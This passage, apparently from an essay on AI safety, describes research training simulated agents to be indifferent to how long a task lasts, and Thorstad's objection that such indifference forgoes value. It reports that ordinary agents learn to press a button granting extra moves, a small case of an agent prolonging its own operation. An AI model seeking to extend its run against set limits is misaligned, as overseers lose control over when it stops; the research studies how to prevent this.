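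Another approach is to train agents to be patient within a task without trying to prolong it. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple simulated agents to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had, without preferring more time to less. In one grid game, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press it, because the extra moves let it collect more coins. The specially trained agent chooses the short or long game with roughly equal probability, then collects as many coins as it can in that game.

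Thorstad objects that this could lose a great deal of value, since the agent would remain indifferent even if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. An agent that must decide for itself how long to work does face this loss, but the loss is much smaller when a manager can see that another month would be worthwhile and extend the task.
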